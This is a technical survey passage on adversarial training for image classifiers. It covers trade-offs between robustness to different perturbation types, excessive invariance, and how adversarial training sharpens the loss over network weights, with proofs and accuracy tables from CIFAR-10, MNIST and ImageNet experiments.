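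Training with a moderately strong attack, ten-step PGD, avoids catastrophic overfitting but doesn't remove uneven robustness. ISEAT reduces the unevenness but leaves disordered robustness in place. Li and Spratling expect that correcting this disorder would improve the balance between accuracy and robustness.

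## Robust to one kind of perturbation, weaker against another

Li and Spratling trained and tested their networks against one type of perturbation, many tiny pixel changes under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Against another type, such a network may be as easy to attack as an undefended network, or even easier. Only the second outcome is evidence that flattening the loss for one attack steepened it for another, so the comparisons below use the undefended network as the baseline.

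### A dataset where no model resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no model can beat guessing against them on average. With two classes, that means an average error of at least one half. Their example is the noisy dataset from the earlier comparison of norms, with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

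$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the weak features reveal together. One attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ and the other an $\ell_1$ budget of 2. The theorem states that every classifier $f$ satisfies

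$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{err}_\infty(f) + \mathrm{err}_1(f)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where each term is the error rate under that attack. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 already achieves one half.

The proof needs only one fixed perturbation per attacker. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts every weak feature by $-2y\eta$, which makes the weak features match those of the other class exactly. The $\ell_1$ attacker changes the strong feature from $x_0$ to $-x_0$, which uses its full budget of 2.

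Now take a positive example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its strong feature still looks positive and its weak features look negative. A negative example after the $\ell_1$ attack has exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. If $f$ answers +1 on a share $a$ of these inputs, it is right on a share $a$ of the attacked positives and $1 - a$ of the attacked negatives. Let $b$ be the share of +1 answers on the mirror-image inputs, which have a negative-looking strong feature and positive-looking weak ones. The accuracies are then

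$$\mathrm{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + 1 - b), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + 1 - a)$$

and they add up to 1. An attacker who searches for the best perturbation can only lower them.

The theorem applies to every classifier, whatever its size, but only when the perturbation budgets are large enough for each attacker to reverse a whole group of features.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and small rotations or translations. They place the features on a grid, where the spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels each way give $N = 49$. A model that relies on the strong feature can fail when the attacker moves that feature among the weak ones. If the model ignores those positions, it has only weak features left, which the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reverse. The average error is at least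 one half minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

### Lack of transfer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against each type of attack separately and against all of them together. The budgets were 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$, 10 in $\ell_1$ and 2 in $\ell_2$ for MNIST, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 in $\ell_1$ for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. An image counts as correct for one type of attack only if every attack of that type failed, and it counts towards union accuracy only if every attack of every type failed.

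| Dataset and training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
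| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

On MNIST, training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks barely changed accuracy under attacks in the other norms. Accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks was 12.1%, compared with 12.4% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, training against one norm improved accuracy under attacks in the other. It could not have lowered accuracy, because the undefended network's accuracy under attack was already zero.

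The near-tie on MNIST depends on using several attacks. Under a gradient-based $\ell_1$ attack alone, accuracy was 13.0% for the undefended network and 66.9% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained one, so the training appears to improve robustness greatly. Under a gradient-free $\ell_1$ attack alone, the figures were 72.1% and 15.0%, so it appears to reduce robustness greatly.

The first layer of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network explains the discrepancy. Its filters learned to stay off until a pixel value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of up to 0.3 rarely switches a filter, and the loss is flat across the $\ell_\infty$ budget. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, where the loss jumps. The gradient at the original image does not show which pixels to push, so gradient-based attacks often fail.

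In this case, training did move the steepness of the loss to just beyond the $\ell_\infty$ budget. But the undefended network was just as vulnerable to $\ell_1$ attacks, so the move barely reduced robustness.

### Noise, fog and contrast

There is better evidence of harm from ordinary image corruptions, which aren't designed to fool a model. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) sorted these corruptions by frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, like grain, while low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, like haze.

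Yin and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. The table gives accuracy averaged over the severities. Shot noise makes images grainy. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, and they removed its brightness and contrast changes.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
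|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and blur, which affect mostly high frequencies, and reduced it on fog and contrast, which affect mostly low ones. The adversarially trained network was also 9 points less accurate on unaltered images, so part of that reduction is not due to the corruption. Its accuracy fell by 17 points on fog, well over that 9-point gap, but by only 5 points on contrast, which is less than the gap. Yin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%, so the harm from contrast may depend on severity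 or on the network.

A more controlled test added noise with a fixed $\ell_2$ length of 8 and varied only its frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one when the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse on high-frequency noise. Adversarial training had evidently made the network less sensitive to fine detail and more reliant on broad structure, and therefore more sensitive to changes in that structure. PGD perturbations fit this pattern, covering all frequencies on the ordinary network but mostly low ones on the adversarially trained network.

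Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained another network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse on fog, where accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the drop to the importance of low frequencies in natural images, because such noise destroys the images' statistics.

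The trade-off also isn't inevitable. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, without losing accuracy on unaltered images, though it still made the network more sensitive at some frequencies. These tests all use random corruptions, so they provide little evidence of how the networks would fare if an attacker searched for the worst low-frequency change.

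### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran such a search for rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. These changes look minor to a person but can be very large in any pixel norm. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. The table gives accuracy against the worst combination.

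| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Rotation only | Translation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.7% | 72.0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.2% | 21.0% | 59.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, accuracy under the combined attack fell from 26.0% to 1.2%, while accuracy on unaltered digits barely changed. Translations caused the drop, since resistance to rotations alone stayed about the same. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's second theorem, but the drop may depend on the network, because in their own MNIST experiment the undefended network already had 0.0% accuracy under rotations and translations.

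The CIFAR-10 results show no clear harm. Accuracy rose slightly under the combined attack, and it fell by 4 and 7 points under the separate attacks, less than the 12-point fall on unaltered images.

The grid search shows that worst-case accuracy is at most 2.8% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 6.0% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained one. When Engstrom and colleagues instead ran 200 steps of PGD, a gradient-based attack, on the angle and shifts, the networks kept 62.7% and 33.2% accuracy. Over angles and shifts, the loss has many low peaks where PGD gets stuck. Picking the worst of 10 random transformations worked better, reducing both networks' accuracy to about 20%.

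### When the flat region is too wide

The perturbations discussed so far leave the correct label unchanged. A large enough perturbation changes it, for example by turning a handwritten 3 into a 5. If a model's output is flat over a region that contains both images, the model will classify the 5 as a 3.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance. They reverse the usual attack by looking for a small change that makes people relabel the image while the model keeps its old answer.

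A smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel norms match human perception poorly. In one ImageNet photograph, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. A model whose output stays the same under every change of that size will fail to recognise the pineapple, but one with a smaller flat region may change its output in response to harmless noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

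They tested the attack on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. The attack succeeded on 21% of the images with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. When it could instead change about 26 pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55%. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and with a limit of 0.4, 88% of those edits changed the label.

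The next table shows how often networks agreed with people on digits whose label had changed, with unaltered digits for comparison.

| Digits | Ordinary training | $\ell_\infty$ training, budget 0.3 | $\ell_2$ training, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels changed | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

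Both adversarially trained networks did worse than the undefended one on every set of altered digits, so adversarial training hurt performance on these digits rather than just failing to improve it. The percentages for the 0.3 budget come from only about 20 digits, but other results support the same conclusion. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with $\ell_\infty$ budgets between 0 and 0.4, agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even budgets below 0.1 made the networks more vulnerable than the undefended one. The unwanted flatness therefore extends well beyond the region that training covers.

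They also tested a network with a proof that no $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4 could alter its answer on 87% of test digits. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same, which is an error when the edit has turned the digit into a different one.

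Flattening can cause excessive invariance, meaning that the model's output changes too little where the true label changes. This happens because the steep region lies beyond the real boundary between the classes, not because the model has become steeper elsewhere.

The experiment also weakens one piece of evidence that flattening need not involve a tradeoff. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images with different labels were 0.737 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Yet for about a fifth of the test images, people saw a different digit in an altered version within 0.3 of the original. MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits, so both its training and test sets lack the ambiguous cases in between, and the classes look farther apart than they are. Adding small rotations and shifts during adversarial training reduced excessive invariance, though networks trained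 with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which $\ell_\infty$ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. The usual limit of 8/255 is well below both.

### Steepness along pixels that carry no information

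Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised a network's accuracy and looked for new steepness in its loss. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 image by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. Because the inserted pixels had the same values in every training image, the network never saw them change during training, and nothing limited the slope of the loss along them.

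Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. AutoAttack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 over the whole enlarged image, reduced it to 0.00%. When Bai and colleagues reset every inserted pixel in the attacked images to its training value, accuracy rose to 86.25%. They conclude that the attacks had concentrated on the inserted pixels, and that the network had gained accuracy by making the loss steep along them.

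The experiment supports the claim about the inserted pixels better than the claim about a trade-off. The ordinary network, without inserted pixels, was 0.01% accurate under AutoAttack, so it had almost no robustness to lose. Like the useless sixth feature in the earlier example, the inserted pixels also carry no information about the label, so removing the slope along them wouldn't have to make the loss steeper elsewhere.

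The 86.25% figure also doesn't measure how robust the network is with the reset in place, because the attacker didn't know about the reset and used much of the budget on changes that it erased. A fair test would attack only the original pixels. Bai and colleagues say they use the reset as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that it is a strong defence. After the reset, accuracy was 88.1% under 20-step PGD but only 60.0% under a similar 10-step attack. Fewer steps would normally do less damage, so the result seems to depend on where each attack happened to place its changes.

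The number of inserted pixels also matters. In the main experiment, 24 of every 25 pixels were inserted. An $\ell_\infty$ attack tends to change most pixels by similar amounts, so nearly all of its changes would fall on inserted pixels even if the loss were equally steep for every pixel.

When the inserted pixels were spaced so that only every second row and column was original, accuracy on unaltered images was still 95.1%, but resetting the inserted pixels restored none of the accuracy lost to AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues found that the reset generally worked badly when the spacing was a multiple of the step by which the network's first layer moves across the image. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the vulnerability being in the inserted pixels, which also complicates the explanation.

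### Training against several types at once

Training against one attack can leave a model vulnerable to others, so Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against all the attack types together. One trains on whichever perturbation gives the highest loss for each image, and the other averages the loss over all the types. The first gave slightly higher union accuracy for the $\ell_p$ attacks, and the joint results in the table above come from it.

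Joint training raised union accuracy from 6.8% for the best network trained on a single perturbation type to 52.4% on MNIST, and from 53.1% to 61.1% on CIFAR-10. But each jointly trained network was less robust to every individual type than a network trained on that type alone. Without this trade-off, union accuracy could have reached 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10.

The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks had enough capacity to reach 100% accuracy on the training set, but they were less accurate on new images. On MNIST, the networks again learned thresholds that hid the gradient from $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, so part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking during training.

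The compute needed for joint training grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types, because each type needs its own attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the $\ell_\infty$ attack took 10 steps per image and the $\ell_1$ attack took 20, so joint training took 30. On MNIST, the three attacks took 240 steps in total, compared with 40 for $\ell_\infty$ alone.

Rotations and translations take less computation to train against. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of 10 random transformations of each image, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under the grid search rose from 2.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 52.8% on ImageNet, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

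A network that withstands each type of perturbation separately can still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between two types, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. For networks trained against both, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had a much smaller effect, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This agrees with their proof that mixing two norms gives an attacker no advantage when the model is linear.

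Defenders also can't train against attacks they haven't thought of. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) took networks trained on one attack and tested them against 12, including simulated snow, colour changes and StAdv, which shifts pixels smoothly by small distances.

| Training attack | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | StAdv | Union of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
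| $\ell_2$ | 84.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 58.4% | 43.5% | 13.2% |
| StAdv | 77.6% | 1.5% | 69.8% | 1.0% |

Against $\ell_2$ attacks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network did almost as well as the $\ell_2$-trained one, but training on $\ell_2$ attacks gave little protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Adding the paper's regularisation penalty to $\ell_\infty$ training raised union accuracy to 16.0% at best.

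*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found a similar imbalance among 21 attacks by fine-tuning a network on one attack for three epochs and measuring how its robustness to the others changed. Training on $\ell_p$ attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural corruptions, while training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to $\ell_p$ attacks. The reduction is relative to the same network before fine-tuning, not to an undefended one.

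Newer methods focus on the three standard norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's multi-norm method. It reports the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The larger set is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 1.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$, so the network must withstand considerably larger changes than in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment.

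Papers define union accuracy differently, so claims about it need checking. *S2O* counts an image only if the network withstands attacks under all three norms, as Tramèr and Boneh did. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the same word for the average of the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which can be much higher. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network averaged 38.2% accuracy over the three norms but withstood all three attacks on only 6.8% of images.

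## How adversarial training can sharpen the loss over the weights

Adversarial training could also sharpen the loss over the weights, because the worst perturbation depends on them. A small change to the weights alters the loss at the attacked example and can change which perturbation is worst.

### A jump in the slope

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), illustrate this with a model that has one weight $w$, one input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{wx})$. The attacker does best by adding $\epsilon$ to the input when $w$ is positive and subtracting it when $w$ is negative, so the adversarial loss is

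$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,w + \epsilon |w|}\big)$$

Without an attack, the slope at $w = 0$ is 0.5. With an attack budget of 0.6, the slope is 0.2 just below zero and 0.8 just above, because the worst input jumps from 0.4 to 1.6 as $w$ crosses zero. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss is now lowest at $w = 0$, where the model ignores its input.

For general models, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gradient over the weights can change between two settings $w_1$ and $w_2$:

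$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(w_1) - \nabla L_\epsilon(w_2)\| \le A\,\|w_1 - w_2\| + 2\epsilon B$$

Here $L_\epsilon$ is the adversarial loss, $A$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and $B$ limits how fast it changes with the input. The last term doesn't shrink as the two weight settings get closer, so the bound allows the gradient to jump by an amount that grows with the perturbation budget.

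This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that jumps occur. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) show that whether they occur depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In a linear classifier, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation follows the sign of each weight. If a weight changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation of the corresponding pixel changes by $2\epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ perturbation points along the weight vector and turns gradually with it, so the adversarial loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero.

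### Whether flatter inputs mean sharper weights

Kanai and colleagues also found a direct link between the two surfaces. Take one weight $w$, one perturbation $\delta$ and the loss

$$L(w, \delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + b\,w\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2$$

where $c$ is the curvature over the input at the worst point and $b$ is how strongly the weight and the input interact. The worst perturbation is $\delta = bw/c$, and substituting it gives an adversarial loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b^2/c)\,w^2$. If $b = 1$, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the curvature over the weight from 2 to 11. When the input surface is flatter, the worst point moves farther for the same change in $w$.

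The general result has the same form, with $A + B^2/c$ as an upper limit on the curvature of the adversarial loss, so flattening the loss over inputs can sharpen it over weights but does not have to. If training lowers both $b$ and $c$ to 0.1, the curvature in the example is only 1.1. The extra curvature exists only while the worst point lies inside the budget. With $b = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.1, this happens when $w$ is between −0.01 and 0.01. Outside this range, the worst point stays at the edge of the budget and the curvature returns to 1.

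### The proof for logistic regression

*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* proves a stronger claim for a simpler model. Logistic regression computes a score $w \cdot x$ and has the loss $\log(1 + \exp(-y\, w \cdot x))$, with labels $y$ of +1 or −1. The worst $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points straight against the right answer, so the adversarial loss is

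$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-y\, w \cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|)\big)$$

The new term, $\epsilon\|w\|$, has the shape of a cone. It is straight along $w$ and curved at right angles to it. For one example, the Hessian over the weights is

$$H = p\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\big(I - \hat{w}\hat{w}^\top\big) + p(1-p)\,x'x'^\top$$

where $x'$ is the attacked example, $p$ is the probability that the model gives it of having the wrong label, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\hat{w}$ is $w$ rescaled to length 1. The first part comes from the movement of the worst point, and the second is the ordinary curvature at the attacked example.

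Yamada and colleagues then assume that training has reached the minimum for each example separately, so each example's gradient is zero. With finite weights, this requires $x' = 0$, which makes $p = 1/2$ and leaves only the first part. The eigenvalues are $\epsilon/(2\|w\|)$ in every direction perpendicular to $w$, and zero along $w$. For weights of a given length, sharpness is therefore proportional to the budget $\epsilon$.

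Random noise doesn't depend on the weights, so the first part of the formula disappears. Yamada and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues fall to zero as training on uniform random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ approaches the minimum. Slightly above the minimum, the noise still adds some curvature, in proportion to its variance, $\epsilon^2/3$.

The contrast is not entirely fair, because the loss is $\log 2$ (about 0.69) in the adversarial case but goes to zero in the random case. The adversarial loss is $\log 2$ because the attack moves every example to exactly zero, which is possible only if all the examples of a class are identical. If a linear model can separate the attacked data, its adversarial loss can also go to zero, and the sharpness then disappears too. The full formula supports the weaker but more useful conclusion that the movement of the worst point adds curvature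 that random noise doesn't, as long as the model still has a noticeable loss on attacked examples.

The experiments agree with the theorem. On handwritten zeros and ones, the three largest eigenvalues rose almost linearly with the budget, and training with random noise left the loss much less sharp than training with attacks did. The loss of a ResNet-18 also looked sharper in plots as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack grew from 5.1 percentage points at a budget of zero to 12.8 at 8/255 and 22.0 at 16/255. For the linear model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, however, the gap never reached 0.2 points, so its greater sharpness did no visible harm.

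### Three sharpness values for the same weights

"Sharpness over the weights" can mean at least three things for an adversarially trained model. Take the logistic regression proof with a budget of 1, weights of length 1 and a correctly classified example $x = y\hat{w}$. The three measures then give different results:

| Loss measured | Curvature along $w$ | Curvature at right angles to $w$ |
|---|---|---|
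| Clean loss, on the original example | 0.20 | 0 |
| Adversarial loss, attack held fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial loss, attack recomputed as the weights change | 0 | 0.50 |

Most measurements on deep networks hold the attack fixed, because differentiating through it takes too much computation. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, measure sharpness this way but warn that the result only approximates the true Hessian. Under suitable conditions, a standard theorem lets researchers treat the worst point as fixed when taking first derivatives, but it doesn't cover second derivatives. In the logistic regression proof, holding the attack fixed misses all of the sharpness.

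In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) expected adversarial training to flatten the loss over the weights and were surprised to find that it sharpened the loss instead. They plotted the loss along random directions in weight space, rescaling the part of each direction for each filter to match the length of that filter's weights. This filter normalisation keeps a network from looking flat just because its weights are large. The ordinarily trained ResNet-32 had the smoothest surface, and the one trained on adversarial images made with FGSM had the sharpest.

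Instead of adversarial training in the usual sense, Prabhu and colleagues made one adversarial copy of each CIFAR-10 image and fine-tuned a fully trained network on the copies and originals together. The copies stayed fixed, so changes in the worst-case perturbation could not have affected the training. The FGSM-trained network had 75.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 12.1% under PGD, so its sharp loss surface may reflect weak training attacks more than robustness. Prabhu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning from an ordinary network may have affected the result.

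*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* raises a different problem with the plots. An attack made for the original weights is weaker against altered weights, so plots that reuse it underestimate the adversarial loss at those weights. Wu, Xia and Wang therefore ran PGD again at every point they plotted.

### Large budgets make training harder

Sharpness matters during training because gradient descent relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over one step. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found problems near both the start and the end of training.

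With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller and the weights stayed closer to their starting values during the first 2,000 updates. For linear models, Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget makes a constant answer the best solution, as in the one-weight example. Deep networks can fail similarly if every neuron in a layer switches off for all training images. The output then no longer depends on the input, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers to repair them. This mostly happens in narrow networks with large budgets.

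In the last 2,000 updates, the pattern reversed. The gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but stayed larger at larger perturbation budgets, so the weights kept moving instead of settling. The 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian also rose with the budget, even after Liu and colleagues adjusted for the scale of the loss.

Another test supports the idea that the movement of the worst point contributes to the curvature. Liu and colleagues shifted the trained weights by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two resulting networks. The perturbations stayed very similar when the shift was along a random direction, but differed much more along the most curved direction, where the error rate under attack also rose sharply. The movement and the curvature clearly occur together, though the test doesn't show how much of the curvature the movement causes.

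Their remedy is to start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually. For a ResNet-18, a linear increase raised robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.3% under a 100-step version of PGD with automatic step sizes, and accuracy on unaltered images almost didn't change. For a VGG network, an older design, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 71.8% to 76.4% but barely changed robust accuracy. Both networks ended training at the same budget as before, so part of the difficulty comes from how training reaches a solution.

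Sitawarin and colleagues also begin with easier attacks. They stop PGD early if an image becomes too hard, judging difficulty by the largest Hessian eigenvalue or by how confidently the network gives a wrong answer. On CIFAR-100, their best model's accuracy was 6% higher on unaltered images and 1% higher under attack than with standard adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting

Even when training succeeds, the robustness may not carry over to new images. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set while it falls on the test set. Wu, Xia and Wang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and reduced the step size tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

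Their plots of the adversarial loss over the weights were flat up to about the peak, then became steadily sharper. The timing does not show which came first, because the lower step size may have caused both. Smaller steps can let a network fit the particular attacked images more closely and settle in sharper regions that larger steps would have moved it out of.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

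Wu, Xia and Wang tested the role of sharpness by penalising it directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, solves

$$\min_w \ \max_{v} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(w + v;\ x_i + \delta_i,\ y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|$$

where $l$ numbers the layers of the network and all the images share the weight perturbation $v$. The limit on $v$ is relative to the size of each layer's weights, which prevents the network from evading it by rescaling its layers. Training repeats three steps for each batch:

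1. Run ten-step PGD on every image, with the weights held fixed.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one uphill step over the weights. In each layer, the step is $\gamma$ times as long as the layer's weights. If those have length 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.005, the step has length 0.1.
3. Compute the gradient at the perturbed weights $w + v$, then use it to update the original weights $w$.

This method is very close to SAM, except that it uses attacked images and sets a limit for each layer. It doesn't solve the double maximisation exactly, because it doesn't recompute the attack after moving the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang tried up to three rounds of alternating between attacking the images and moving the weights, but the extra rounds helped little. The default version makes training about 8% slower.

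The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. "Best" is the highest value during training, and "last" is the value after the final epoch.

| Dataset | Standard, best | Standard, last | With weight perturbation, best | With weight perturbation, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
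| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |

Weight perturbation nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also raised the best accuracy, which ordinary weight penalties and two forms of data augmentation did not. A WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.6% to 54.0% with standard adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. These are also best values, chosen using test results, so they are probably all slightly too high.

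Random weight perturbations didn't help. They had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as adversarial perturbations only 0.5% as large, and at that size they made the network hard to train. Too much flattening also hurt. At $\gamma = 0.02$, the loss surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smallest, but both accuracies were lower.

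This is better evidence that sharpness matters than the timing of robust overfitting is, because the method intervenes on sharpness. But it also makes the weights in deeper layers smaller, among other changes.

Kanai and colleagues smoothed the loss with EntropySGD, an optimiser that follows an average over nearby weights instead of the worst case. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2%. Weight perturbation gave 49.9%, and the two together gave 50.5%.

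### Step size and the limit on sharpness

The training objective can make the loss sharper over the weights, but the optimiser limits how sharp a solution can be. Suppose gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $s$ is the curvature. Each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta s$. With a step size of 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so $w$ shrinks in magnitude towards zero. A curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so $w$ grows in magnitude with every step. The boundary between shrinking and growing is $s = 2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

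In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during ordinary training until it is close to this boundary of $2/\eta$, and then oscillates around it. They called this pattern the edge of stability. In that regime, the step size largely determines how sharp the network is.

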